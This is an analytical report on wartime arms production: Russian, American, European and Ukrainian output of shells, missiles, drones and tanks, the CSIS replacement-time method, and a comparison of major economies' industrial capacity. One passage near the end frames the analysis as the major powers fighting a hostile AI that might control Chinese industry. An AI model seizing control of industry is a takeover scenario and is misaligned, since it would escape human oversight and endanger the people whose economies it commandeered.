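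Most of the tanks that reached the army in the first years were old ones. The newsletter Basedment cites a 2024 NATO estimate that 86 per cent of Russian tank output was refurbished. The Estonian service thought that workers could restore one in every three or four stored vehicles, using the rest for parts. Some deliveries may also be repaired battle-damaged tanks. Jakub Janovsky, who documents equipment losses from photographs, warns in Geekweek's *Rosyjska fabryka ma problem. Zamiast budować nowe T-90M, remontuje szrot* that analysts sometimes count repaired tanks as new. Speer's officials probably inflated German aircraft output by counting repaired aircraft as new.

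### Missiles and long-range drones

Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in late 2026 that Russia could make more than 200 cruise and ballistic missiles a month (UA.NEWS's *Russia produces more than 200 missiles each month*). NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026) gives these figures for the main types:

| Missile | Made per month | Stock |
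|---|---|---|
| Kh-101 cruise missile | 80 (target) | under 100 |
| Iskander-M ballistic missile | 65 | 115 |
| RM-48U, a converted air-defence missile | 40 | 400 |
| Kalibr cruise missile | 29 | 450 |
| Onyx anti-ship missile | 8 | 600 |
| Zircon hypersonic missile | 4 | 120 |

These estimates cover only 2026, so they don't give a growth rate. They may also be too high for the Kh-101. Oleksandr Zaruba, a researcher at a Ukrainian state weapons institute, put Kh-101 output in spring 2026 at 40 to 50 a month (Головне в Україні's *Росія виробляє більше балістичних ракет, ніж США — ракет для Patriot*). Ukrainian intelligence reported that some batches went back to the factory because missiles failed to separate cleanly from the bomber.

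At current production rates, Russia could rebuild its stock of Iskander-M missiles in under two months but would need more than six years to rebuild its stock of Onyx missiles. Total missile stocks hardly changed between July and October 2026 despite heavy use, which suggests that factories were replacing missiles about as fast as Russia used them. North Korea has also supplied some ballistic missiles.

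Drone production grew faster. Russia first imported Shahed attack drones from Iran, then began building them as the Geran. State orders rose from about 12,000 in 2024 to more than 100,000 for 2026, according to Vadym Skibitskyi, the deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence (LB.ua's *Росія замовила понад 100 тисяч "Шахедів" на 2026 рік* (2026)). Orders therefore doubled about every eight months, but these figures don't measure deliveries, and the 2026 figure includes cheap Gerbera decoys made of plywood and foam.

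By October 2026 actual output was about 10,000 drones a month. About 4,000 were jet-powered attack drones and 2,000 were the older propeller type, so around 60 per cent were identifiably armed. If the 2026 orders had the same mix and the 2024 orders included no decoys, the doubling time for armed drones was closer to ten months. Russia had only started shifting production to jets that summer, because Ukrainian machine-gun crews were shooting down the slower model. American bomber plants took far longer to change designs, but a drone is a much simpler aircraft.

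### Sanctions and scarce inputs

Western governments tried to cut off the machine tools and electronics that Russia could not make well itself, but Russia bought many of them through intermediaries in other countries, particularly China and Hong Kong. Chinese firms also sold it their own machine tools and components. Skibitskyi said that most of the critical parts in Russia's precision weapons were still foreign, many from American and European companies. Buying through intermediaries adds cost and delay, and the Estonian service found that component quality fluctuated.

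Russian industry has replaced some imports. Before the war, its gunpowder makers relied almost entirely on Central Asian cotton to make nitrocellulose, their main ingredient. Since 2023 they have also been making nitrocellulose from Russian wood and flax, probably successfully.

Russia's supply of acid for explosives is a worse weakness. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports that only one plant, at Berezniki in the Urals, makes the mixture of nitric and sulphuric acids the explosives industry uses. Berezniki and one other plant make nearly all the concentrated nitric acid that can replace this mixture. A long stoppage at these plants would disrupt ammunition production across the country. The European Union had not sanctioned either plant's owner, because both owners also make fertilizer.

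Gun barrels are scarce too. The commentator Jason Jay Smart says a standard howitzer barrel lasts 1,500 to 2,500 shots, so a gun firing 400 rounds a month needs a new barrel after four to six months. In *Russia Stockpiles NEW HOWITZERS Near Finland as Frontline Guns Fail*, Smart (2026) argues that worn barrels are crippling Russian artillery and points to a 75 per cent fall in daily fire. But most of that fall had happened by late 2023, when Russia was also short of shells, so the fall is weak evidence of a new crisis.

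### The cost at home

CSIS, using figures from a Stockholm research institute, puts Russian military spending at 7.5 per cent of GDP in 2025, but thinks the true figure is higher because this one leaves out loans made outside the budget. Even a much higher figure would be far below the Soviet Union's 61 per cent in 1942.

The government plans to spend 17.1 trillion roubles ($203 billion) on defence in 2027, 27 per cent more than it had previously budgeted for that year, according to Reuters' *Russia raises 2027 military spending by 27%, budget documents show* (2026). It budgeted 12.1 trillion for 2026, but actual spending is secret, so the actual increase from 2026 to 2027 may be smaller than the difference between the two budgets. The economist Janis Kluge estimated military spending at 5.9 trillion roubles in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

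Ukrainian intelligence calculates that Russia's defence budget for 2027 will equal 6.9 per cent of GDP (Censor.NET's *Russia will increase its military spending to record high in 2027*). It also puts weapons purchases at $146 billion, or 55 per cent of all planned war spending. That implies total planned war spending of about $266 billion, or roughly 9 per cent of GDP.

Russia has had more trouble finding workers than money. Unemployment fell below 3 per cent during the war, so Russia lacked the pool of unemployed workers that the United States had in 1940. The arms industry has been short of skilled workers since at least 2023. Higher military spending and wages pushed up prices, and in October 2024 the central bank raised its main interest rate to 21 per cent, which made borrowing very expensive for civilian firms. It began to cut the rate in June 2025. By early 2026 civilian industries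 were shrinking while arms production grew (IntelliNews' *Estonia warns of rising Russian pressure and global power shifts*).

During 2026, the Russian government doubled its forecast of that year's deficit from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent of GDP (Lebanon24's *قفزة في ميزانية الدفاع الروسية*). For 2027, it plans to raise taxes, cut road and municipal upkeep by 25 per cent, and make smaller cuts to health and social spending. It can still pay for the war, but more of the cost now falls on civilians.

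### Was Russia living on its stocks?

Analysts have disagreed since 2022 about whether Russia has built an arms industry that can sustain the war or is using up Soviet stockpiles. In November 2022, an employee of Uralvagonzavod's parent company said the army was catastrophically short of almost all equipment. But in early 2024, Estonian intelligence forecast that Russia could keep supplying shells as its refurbishable stock ran out, and that restored vehicles would cover losses for several more years. The forecast was right about shells, as output rose in both 2024 and 2025.

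In 2025, analysts disagreed about whether Russia had run out of usable tanks. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported that only scrap remained at long-term storage bases, and the Israeli analyst David Sharp thought Russia was "in bad shape" for tanks. Ivan Stupak, a former Ukrainian intelligence officer, agreed that Russia might not have enough for large offensives but thought it was too early to say it had run out. Basedment expected usable stored T-80s, an older model, to be gone by mid-2026.

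In 2026 some of Russia's military storage bases began to fill again. One base north of Moscow held more than 760 tanks at the start of the war, but its stock later fell to 102. In October the satellite-image analyst Covert Cabal identified 57 T-90Ms there, with about 90 per cent confidence (UA.NEWS, *Russia has begun returning tanks to rear storage bases*). Other bases were receiving infantry fighting vehicles and new artillery (Militarnyi, *Russia Replenishes Stockpiles With New and Refurbished Armored Vehicles and Artillery*, 2026).

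Analysts were largely right that Russia's old stocks were running down, but the shortage they expected did not stop the war. New production is only part of the reason. Covert Cabal thinks Russia is storing its best tanks because drones have made them too vulnerable to use, so its factories have fewer losses to replace. If Russia went back to large armoured attacks, the new reserve might not last long.

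The wider economy also held up, though under growing strain. In February 2026 the Estonian service expected the risk of economic and social instability to rise that year but thought complete collapse highly unlikely (Estonian World's *Russia has no intention of attacking Estonia this year*). By late 2026 the deficit had widened, but the government was planning its largest defence budget of the war.

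### What partial mobilization achieved

Russia's ammunition output doubled about every 12 months over four years, compared with about every eight months for American combat munitions between 1940 and 1943. That is fast for a country spending less than a tenth of its income on war, but the growth was in a narrow range of goods, started from a very low level, and took place in an industry that had plants to reopen. Tank production was harder to expand, and Russia met most of its early needs by restoring old vehicles.

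Ammunition output also took about a year and a half to rise substantially, and Russia could not have fought at the same intensity in that time without its Soviet stocks. Even in 2025, its factories made only about a third as many rounds a day as its army had fired at the peak in 2022. A country without such a stockpile, or without foreign suppliers to add to it, would have had to fight a much smaller war until its own output rose.

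## Ammunition and drone production since 2022 in the United States, Europe and Ukraine

Russia could fire stockpiled Soviet shells while its factories expanded. Ukraine had much smaller stocks and came to depend on its allies for 155 mm howitzer shells, the standard NATO artillery round. The United States alone has sent more than three million (Altman, 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*). American factories were making about 14,000 a month when Russia invaded.

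The US Army set out to produce 100,000 artillery rounds (155-millimeter) a month by October 2025. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (July 2026) found that output had reached only 36,000 a month by March 2026, according to Altman. Since February 2022, US output has doubled about every 36 months, compared with about every 12 for Russian ammunition. At the March 2026 rate, American factories would need more than eight years to replace the 3.6 million rounds that have left US stocks since the invasion.

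The US Army's production of 155mm shells reached 28,000 a month by February 2024, according to Inside Defense, and about 40,000 later that year, a doubling time of roughly 21 months. Minadeo (2025) found in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* that it was still 40,000 in July 2025. The targets below are those the Army announced in February 2024, as listed in Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025).

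| Month | Target (shells a month) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 60,000 | about 40,000 |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | 40,000 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | no figure |
| March 2026 | 100,000 | 36,000 |

The fall from 40,000 to 36,000 may be real, or the Army and the Inspector General may have counted differently.

Longer hours produced much of the early increase. The Army's main forging plant, in Scranton, Pennsylvania, went from one shift to three and ran almost around the clock. The U.S. Army's *US Army and industry partners mobilize to boost US artillery production* credits added shifts and spending on suppliers for the rise to 30,000 shells a month. Further increases depended on new equipment and plants.

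### The stages of a shell

The U.S. Army defines a complete shot as a projectile filled with explosive, a fuze, a primer and a propelling charge (Dawoud, 2025, *Army seeks to expand and accelerate 155 mm production*). According to the Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*, steel for most American shells has gone from Ohio to Scranton and nearby Wilkes-Barre, where workers forge it into hollow bodies. A plant in Iowa then fills the bodies with explosive and seals them. Other plants make the propelling charge, which throws the shell out of the gun, and the fuze, which sets off the explosive.

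The slowest stage of production limits how many complete artillery rounds a country can make. Suppose that each month a country can make 50,000 shell bodies, fill 80,000 with explosive, and supply propellant charges for 60,000 shots and fuzes for 90,000. It can produce 50,000 complete rounds a month. If it doubles its output of shell bodies, the total rises only to 60,000, because it has no propellant charges for more.

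American officials kept finding new limits on production. Doug Bush, the Army's acquisition chief, was most worried about explosives in February 2024, according to Army Times' *US Army hunts for explosives to meet increased munitions output goals* (2024). The United States had not made TNT since 1986 and had been buying it from Ukraine and Russia, so the Army had to find suppliers in South America, Australia and Asia.

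By October 2025 Major General John Reim, who ran ammunition programmes for the armed forces, was calling propelling charges the limiting factor (Breaking Defense, *Army 'hitting stride' with 155mm production*, 2025). The charges needed a grade of nitrocellulose that no American plant could make, so the Army imported it from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada. It also revived an older charge that uses a different grade. That charge had been out of production for more than 20 years, according to the U.S. Army's *JPEO A&A and industry open new 155mm production facility in Illinois*.

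Military Times reported that the Inspector General then named metal bodies as the obstacle to reaching 100,000 rounds a month. These are the plants that make the bodies, with figures from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

| Plant | Goal (bodies a month) | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
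| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The total of 46,000 shell bodies is 10,000 more than the Army's output of finished rounds. If both figures are right, some later stage was limiting production in March, and the supply of shell bodies would become the limit only as output rose.

Filling capacity is growing faster. With new plants in Kansas and Arkansas and improvements in Iowa, the Army expects to have the capacity to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. Output will reach that rate only if the other stages of production keep up. In June 2025 the Army was counting on four new plants to raise output past 100,000 a month in early 2026. The Mesquite and Ingersoll plants make shell bodies and the Kansas and Arkansas plants fill them, so adding their capacities would count many shells twice.

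Firing more shells also wears out more gun barrels. The US Army makes large barrels at a single arsenal, Watervliet in New York. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that Ukraine needed more than 30 new barrels a month for one type of howitzer, more than Watervliet could supply. In late 2026 the Army was looking for other manufacturers that could make up to ten a month within three years (Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026)).

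### The Mesquite plant

The Mesquite plant accounts for 30,000 of the 55,000 missing shell bodies. According to the Inspector General, the Army spent $469 million on the plant. By March 2026, it had not made one body that met the contract's specifications.

In 2022 General Dynamics was the only company making 155 mm shell bodies in the United States. It proposed buying a production line from Repkon, a Turkish company, rather than copying the methods it used at Scranton. Army officials expected adapting the existing line to be quicker than ordering new machines. But Repkon had designed it for an older shell, the M107. The Army wanted the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier and uses a different steel.

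The investigative newsroom ProPublica interviewed 36 people who had worked for the company, the Army, the Pentagon or the White House. Former officials said that the equipment had never made the newer shell and that visiting inspectors never saw a full line in operation. Congress had suspended the usual rules on competitive bidding to speed up aid to Ukraine, and the Army considered no rival proposals. It ordered three lines, although General Dynamics had pitched one.

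The Army awarded the contract in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024. Workers told ProPublica that robots caught fire, that a machine meant to stretch the steel often cracked it, and that the presses regularly had to be hit with a sledgehammer. The Army halted two of the three lines in August 2025. General Dynamics says ProPublica mischaracterized what happened, but the Army does not dispute that the plant failed to produce usable parts. The Army now puts the cost at $533 million.

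The Mesquite plant had not produced an acceptable shell body 40 months after the contract. The Willow Run plant produced its first bomber, a far more complicated product, 17 months after breaking ground.

General Dynamics is replacing most of the Turkish machines with traditional ones, has pledged $200 million of its own money, and expects to start production in 2027. The Army now plans to get 20,000 bodies a month from Mesquite and 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028. If Scranton and Ingersoll also meet their goals, total capacity would reach 100,000 a month about three years late. But General Dynamics is finishing the plant mainly to supply foreign buyers, so much of its output may not go to the Army.

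Another American ammunition programme has done almost as badly. A federal watchdog found that the contractor for the US Army's new 120mm tank shell delivered 1.5 per cent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell*).

### European shells

In March 2023, European Union governments promised Ukraine a million artillery rounds within a year. They delivered a little over half by the deadline and approached a million only in late 2024. Some of these rounds came from existing stocks, so the deliveries don't measure production.

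European production figures mostly describe capacity. The European Commission put the EU's capacity at a million shells a year in January 2024 and aimed for two million by the end of 2025. Later in 2024, a group of news organizations including Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty quoted an industry source who thought real capacity was about a third of the official figure. Even a correct capacity figure would overstate what Ukraine could receive, because European firms also supplied other countries. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, said in late 2023 that these exports took about 40 per cent of the firms' output.

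Shortages of propellant and explosives also limited European production. A Commission programme to expand ammunition output put about €372 million of its €513 million into increasing the supply of both. The EU had only one large TNT producer, Nitro-Chem in Poland, and its nitrocellulose makers bought much of their cotton fibre from China.

Rheinmetall, a German arms company, had more success with a new factory than General Dynamics did. It broke ground on a shell plant at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it 18 months later, planning to make 25,000 shells in 2025 and 350,000 a year by 2027. General Dynamics' Mesquite plant also took 18 months to open, counting from its contract, but Rheinmetall was expanding a site where it already made ammunition.

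### Air-defence interceptors

Interceptors are missiles that shoot down aircraft or other missiles. They are much harder to make than shells because each needs a rocket motor and usually a seeker, the sensor that guides it to a fast-moving target.

American forces used Patriot and THAAD interceptors heavily in the 2026 war with Iran. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* relays CSIS estimates that the United States began the war with about 2,200 modern Patriot interceptors and 452 longer-range THAAD interceptors, and might have fired as much as 67 per cent of the Patriots and 48 per cent of the THAADs. CNN's sources estimated that it had used about half of the Patriots and nearly 80 per cent of the THAADs. Even the lower Patriot estimate implies that the war used up more Patriots than American factories made in a year.

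The Pentagon has since signed long contracts for more. The table gives yearly production at the start of the expansion and the planned rate.

| Interceptor | Starting rate | Planned rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE (Patriot) | about 600 | 2,000 |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 |
| SM-6 (fired from ships) | about 125 | over 500 |

Mark Cancian of CSIS told Federal News Network that Patriot production had already risen from about 150 a year to 300 and then 600. Gulf News gives 2030 as the date for reaching 2,000 a year, while Military Times' *Lockheed invests $300M in Texas plant to feed missile surge* (2026) describes an increase over seven years under an agreement signed in January 2026. Output would have to double about every three years to reach the target by the end of 2030, or every four if the increase takes all seven years.

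The new contracts had done little to increase deliveries by November 2026. The Pentagon was receiving roughly 20 Patriot interceptors a month and expected no THAAD interceptors that year. Allies were taking about half of total Patriot production. Lockheed Martin, which makes both interceptors, was still installing machines. According to Gulf News, solid rocket motors are the biggest constraint, and Northrop Grumman has become a second supplier of motors for the Patriot. Lockheed is also placing a $14.7 billion order with Boeing to triple production of Patriot seekers.

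### Ukraine's small drones

Most of Ukraine's small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into a target while watching video from an onboard camera. Ukraine's defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million of them in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. If it carried out the plan in full, purchases roughly tripled in a year, a doubling time of less than eight months.

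In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine could make four million drones a year. Officials later put actual output in 2024 at about 2.2 million drones of all types. They often blamed the difference on a lack of money to place orders.

An FPV drone consists mainly of a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small explosive charge. A workshop can buy the parts and assemble them by hand. Ukraine had a handful of drone makers before the invasion and hundreds by 2025. If one of these firms failed, others could take over its orders, but no other plant had the spare capacity to make Mesquite's 30,000 shell bodies.

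The makers could also change their designs quickly. When electronic jamming began cutting the link between pilot and drone, Russian and then Ukrainian makers built versions controlled through a trailing optical fibre. A drone workshop has few specialized tools to discard when a design changes, though frequent changes can still leave it with unneeded parts.

The growth depended heavily on China, which supplied many of the motors, batteries, magnets and electronics and restricted exports of some drone parts in 2023 and 2024. Ukrainian firms have been replacing Chinese parts. In 2025 one of them, Vyriy, delivered 1,000 drones that it said contained no Chinese parts, a tiny fraction of the year's planned purchases. The US Army also wants to make attack drones by the million. Its acting secretary, Adam Telle, said in October 2026 that such a drone was "a flying supply chain" and that the country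 did not control enough of that chain (MeriTalk's *Army Plans 'Manufacturing Rodeo' to Test Industrial Supply Chain*).

Drone and shell production figures are not directly comparable. An FPV drone usually carries a kilogram or two of explosive, while an M795 shell carries about 11 kilograms. Drones can chase moving vehicles, but they need trained pilots, and many never reach a target.

### Low orders and physical limits

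Drone output grew faster than shell and missile output mainly because factories were already making the parts. Chinese firms produced motors, batteries and cameras in huge numbers for civilian customers, so Ukraine could expand production by buying and assembling them. Shell bodies, TNT and missile seekers have almost no civilian market, so the capacity to make them depends on what armies order in peacetime.

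Western armies had ordered little ammunition before 2022. In early 2022 the United States was making 14,000 shells a month, just enough to cover what the Army and Marine Corps typically used in training, Breaking Defense reported. Cancian explains that American planners after the Cold War expected short regional wars, and that the services preferred to buy ships and aircraft they could use for 30 years. Manufacturers sized their plants for these small orders. They are still reluctant to expand without long-term contracts, because orders may disappear when the fighting stops.

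Cancian's comparison of missiles supports this explanation. He expects the United States to rebuild its stock of JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, relatively quickly because it has bought the missile steadily for years. He expects it to take four or five years to rebuild its stocks of Patriots and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which it bought in smaller numbers. Competition for Patriot output among the 18 countries that use the system probably also contributes to the difference.

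Low orders explain the lack of capacity in 2022 better than they explain the delays since. By June 2025 the Army had put nearly $5 billion into expanding 155 mm production, according to Defense One, so it wasn't short of money or demand, but it still had to wait for machinery. Reim said specialized foreign manufacturers made much of what the new plants needed and had long backlogs. The Army's next filling plant in Iowa, which it ordered in August 2025, will probably take four years to build (Demarest 2025, *Army kickstarts plans for huge artillery ammo factory in Iowa*).

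Low orders also caused some of this waiting, because American machinery makers had little reason to stay in a business with so few customers. A government could have avoided much of the wait for shells by paying to keep spare plants and suppliers ready. Technical limits probably matter more for interceptors, which are more complicated, and spare assembly lines would be of little use without more motors and seekers.

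A country fighting for survival might accept risks that peacetime buyers avoid, such as ordering untested machines. The Army did that at the Mesquite plant to save time, and production there will begin at least two years late.

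## Measuring surge capacity in today's major economies

American shell production shows how far output of a single product can fall short of a target. To estimate surge capacity across a whole arsenal, Cancian and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calculated the replacement time of American weapons. Their formula is

replacement time = L + (I − L × P) / S

where I is the stock, P is normal yearly output, S is maximum yearly output and L is the lead time, in years, before output reaches S. The subtraction accounts for weapons that factories make at the normal rate while production is rising.

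Patriot interceptors show how much lead time matters. McGinn (2026), in *Accelerating Warfighting Capabilities*, puts the American stock before the war with Iran at 2,330. Factories make about 600 a year, and the Pentagon wants 2,000 a year. If output stayed at 600 for two years and then rose to 2,000, factories would make 1,200 in the first two years and the rest in another seven months, replacing the whole stock in about 2.6 years. If the increase took four years, they would replace the stock at the old rate before output rose. Both results assume that American forces get every missile, although allies take about half.

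In the CSIS study, replacement time for 38 major programmes averaged 8.4 years at the maximum rate in the budget papers and 13.8 years at the normal rate of one shift a day.

Those 38 programmes exclude ships, which the study treated separately. The averages below for other types of equipment seem to also include smaller programmes, which would explain why they are all under 8.4.

| Type | Replacement time at surge rate (years) |
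|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicles | 3.3 |
| Ground systems | 5.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 |
| Missiles and munitions | 6.9 |
| Satellites and other space systems | 7.0 |
| Supply ships | 11 |
| Submarines | 20 |
| Destroyers and other large surface warships | 40 |
| Aircraft carriers | 54 |

The submarine figure looks like a mistake. The study lists 71 submarines, a surge rate of three a year and 8.6 years to deliver one, so by its own method replacing them all would take about 32 years. Even one lost ship would take three to eight years to replace, according to Breaking Defense's *US War Surge Production Too Slow, CSIS Finds*, so a navy would probably have to fight the rest of the war without it.

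The underlying data are poor. One Army trailer programme reported a maximum rate four times its single-shift rate, even though only three shifts fit in a day. Other offices seemed to have tripled their normal rate without checking whether the plant could produce that much. The researchers dropped nine major programmes with implausible data. They also lacked figures for how long a plant needs to reach its maximum rate, so they used the lead time for any production increase, which is probably too short.

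### What replacement time leaves out

An army at war needs to replace its losses, which can be much larger or smaller than its whole stock. For example, Cancian and colleagues assume, based on past wars, that intense fighting destroys about 1 per cent of a tank force each day. If all 15 American armoured brigades were fighting, they would lose about 390 tanks a month, while factories could make 29. Tanks from training units and repair depots would keep the brigades at full strength for about two months, but by the tenth month only 158 tanks would be left. Even doubling or tripling production would hardly change this outcome.

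Replacement time also excludes output from new factories. This omission matters little in the first year of a war but a great deal by the fifth. It distorts the ship figures most, because a government with decades to rebuild its fleet would also have time to build shipyards.

The method also doesn't account for simpler substitutes. A country that lost its best missiles might buy a larger number of cheap ones instead of rebuilding the old stock. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) recommends investing in cheap weapons that manufacturers can build with commercial methods. The US Air Force plans to buy nearly 27,000 cruise missiles over five years at $218,000 each, about a twentieth the price of the Navy's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. But Stars and Stripes (2026) reported in July that the cheaper weapons were not yet in production, and they may not be able to do the same job.

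Other omissions make the estimates too optimistic. The study calculates each weapon's replacement time separately, but different weapons often need parts from the same supplier. *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base Is Not Prepared for a Possible Conflict* (Jones, 2023) reports that a single company, Williams International, makes the engines for most American cruise missiles. Two missile plants that use its engines could triple their output only if Williams also tripled its engine deliveries to them, however much spare capacity the plants had.

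### How soon long-range missiles would run out

CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan about two dozen times in 2022. American forces typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks, including 4,000 Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missiles and 450 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles. They ran out of the anti-ship missiles within the first week in every game. Jones notes that each of these missiles takes nearly two years to make and that the American budget for 2023 proposed buying only 88, about a fifth of the number fired in a typical game.

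The JASSM stock has grown since, but the 4,400 missiles that McGinn estimates were available before the war with Iran would still last little more than three weeks at the rate they were fired in the game. Other armies have similar problems. In an exercise with American and French forces, a British division used up Britain's stocks of critical munitions in just over a week.

A war game depends on its designers' assumptions, and commanders who saw a stock running low might ration it. Rationing would make the stock last longer but reduce the number of targets they could hit each day, and the stock would probably still run out before new production arrived. CSIS, in its report on whether American industry is on a wartime footing, gives manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for critical munitions. McGinn's delivery timelines for seven important missiles are longer, at 42 to 64 months.

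A later CSIS exercise on a prolonged war over Taiwan started from this gap between using up stocks and receiving surge production. CSIS's *Strengthening Surge Capacity* (2026) cites an earlier war game, which estimated that even in the most optimistic outcome of an invasion, the United States and its allies would lose 290 combat aircraft and 24 ships in four weeks. Given manufacturing lead times, extra missiles ordered on the first day would begin to arrive more than two years later. Until then, the allies would have only their remaining stocks and deliveries already scheduled.

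Those deliveries would be small because they depend on orders placed years earlier. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, which estimates American stocks after the fighting with Iran, gives this reason for low near-term missile deliveries. CSIS wrote that "the problem today isn't money; it's time", in a passage that PBS quotes, and larger budgets can't quickly increase deliveries.

Most planning has focused on the beginning of a war. *Connecting the Kill Chain to the Supply Chain* (McGrath, Matlik and Pinon Fischer, 2026) describes an industry working group that simulated what forces would need after the first 60 days. The paper stresses spare parts as well as munitions, because aircraft wear out faster when they fly more often, and a country could have enough missiles but lack working aircraft to launch them.

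### Comparing whole economies

Nobody has published comparable replacement times for the other major powers, so analysts compare their surge capacity using broader economic measures.

| Economy | Manufacturing value added, 2023 ($ trillion) | Crude steel, 2024 (million tonnes) | Ships built, 2023 (% of world tonnage) | Military spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.7 | 1,005 | 51 | 1.7 |
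| United States | 2.8 | 80 | under 1 | 3.1 |
| European Union | 2.7 | 130 | about 2 | 1.9 |
| Japan | 0.9 | 84 | 15 | 1.4 |
| South Korea | 0.4 | 64 | 28 | 2.6 |
| Russia | 0.3 | 71 | under 1 | 7.5 |

The industrial figures are rounded from World Bank, World Steel Association and United Nations trade data. The military spending figures are for 2025, except those for the European Union and South Korea, which are for 2024.

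The size of China's lead depends heavily on the measure. China has about 40 per cent of the six economies' manufacturing value added but makes 70 per cent of their steel. Value added is the value of what factories produce minus what they pay for materials and services. It covers all of manufacturing, but a dollar of perfume counts as much as a dollar of machine parts. Exchange rates can also change a country's rank even if its factories stay the same.

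Steel output is measured in tonnes, so it avoids the problem of prices, but steel rarely limits modern arms production. A country short of missile seekers, for example, cannot build more missiles by making more steel. Even in the Second World War, American munitions output grew far faster than steel output.

Shipbuilding tonnage is a good guide to how many cargo ships a country could build, but a weaker guide to how many warships it could build, because warships need weapons, sensors and much more labour per tonne. The United States builds hardly any merchant ships but can build nuclear submarines, which South Korea has never built. South Korean yards have the docks and welders that American yards lack, and the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha has agreed to invest $5 billion in a yard in Philadelphia.

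Machine tools are probably a better indicator of capacity for a long mobilization, because new arms plants can't open without them. China makes more of them than any other country, but it still imports many of its most precise tools, mainly from Japan and Germany. A count of machines or their total value would not show this weakness.

Spare capacity is harder to compare. Factories in both the United States and China have recently run at roughly three quarters of capacity. In principle, a factory at that level could raise output by a third without expanding. But the spare capacity may be in cement or cars when the army needs explosives, and managers estimating full capacity in peacetime may assume far fewer shifts than a plant would work in war.

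Counts of manufacturing workers similarly do not show shortages of particular skills. The House Select Committee on China lists a shortage of engineers among the weaknesses of the American arms industry. New workers may also need security clearances, which Cancian and colleagues expect to delay hiring in a surge.

Military spending measures current effort better than potential output. CSIS uses the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's figure of 1.7 per cent of GDP for China but thinks it seriously understates Chinese spending. The Russian figure is probably too low as well. A given sum also buys more weapons where wages and prices are lower. Japan's low figure probably means both that it has more room to mobilize than a country already spending heavily and that it has fewer arms factories to expand.

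### Where supply is concentrated

If the major powers fought a hostile AI together, China's factories would be their largest industrial asset. If China stayed out, or the AI controlled Chinese industry, the other five economies would still have 60 per cent of the group's manufacturing value added but only 30 per cent of its steel. They would also lose their main supplier of many parts, including the motors and batteries in Ukraine's drones.

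Magnets would be among the hardest things to replace. Manufacturers use the strongest ones, which contain a group of 17 metals called rare earths, in missile guidance, radars and electric motors. According to CSIS, China mines 69 per cent of the world's rare earths, refines nearly 90 per cent and makes more than 90 per cent of the magnets. China restricted exports in April and October 2025, then suspended the restrictions for a year as part of a trade truce. American output of rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tons in 2022 to 8,900 in 2025, but CSIS expects a full supply chain outside China to take several more years.

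Advanced chips depend on even fewer sites. Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Many weapons use older chips, which more countries can make. But Jones warns that a war over Taiwan could cause a worldwide chip shortage, which would affect factory equipment as well as weapons.

The supply of explosives is no less vulnerable. Russia and the European Union each depend on a few chemical plants, and Jones reports that one main company supplies the explosive and propellant materials for most American missiles. He also says the Holston ammunition plant in Tennessee has few or no substitutes.

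The risk from this concentration depends on the opponent. A government that controls a supply can cut it off, but it can also be persuaded to restore it. If an attacker destroyed the plant, negotiation could not bring the supply back. Stockpiles of magnets and explosives would help in either case, while a second supplier would help against sabotage only if the attacker could not reach both.

A joint defence would also require rivals to share designs they have spent decades keeping secret. Chinese factories could not make American missiles without drawings, test equipment and approved materials. Preparation is limited even among allies. *Establishing a Manufacturing Security Program* (McGinn, Buda and colleagues, 2026) examined seven American schemes for working with industry and found that they largely ignored allied capacity.

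### What a large civilian economy can contribute

A country with ten times as many car factories as its enemy does not have ten times the capacity to make missiles. Car plants have no safe place to handle explosives, and their workers have no experience with missile seekers. Jones explains that even an established munitions plant may have to buy land before it can expand, because the law requires a safe distance between explosives and the public. Complicated weapons also have many parts. The F-35 fighter has about 300,000 different parts, and the United States took several years to replace the 1,000 that Turkey made.

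Peacetime agreements with civilian firms could shorten the conversion to wartime production, but governments have little experience of using them for manufacturing. McGinn and colleagues rated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet highest among the schemes they studied, but it gives the Pentagon access to existing airliners and doesn't require firms to build more. They considered the Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, which is meant to increase production, too new to judge. A pandemic agreement that did involve manufacturing came too late to help.

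For the first year or two of a war, replacement times and existing stocks are therefore better guides than the size of the civilian economy. They become less useful after that. CSBA expects a long war between the United States and China to require production far beyond surge capacity, so most of the output would have to come from plants that are not making weapons now. Those plants would get their steel, machine tools and engineers from civilian industry.

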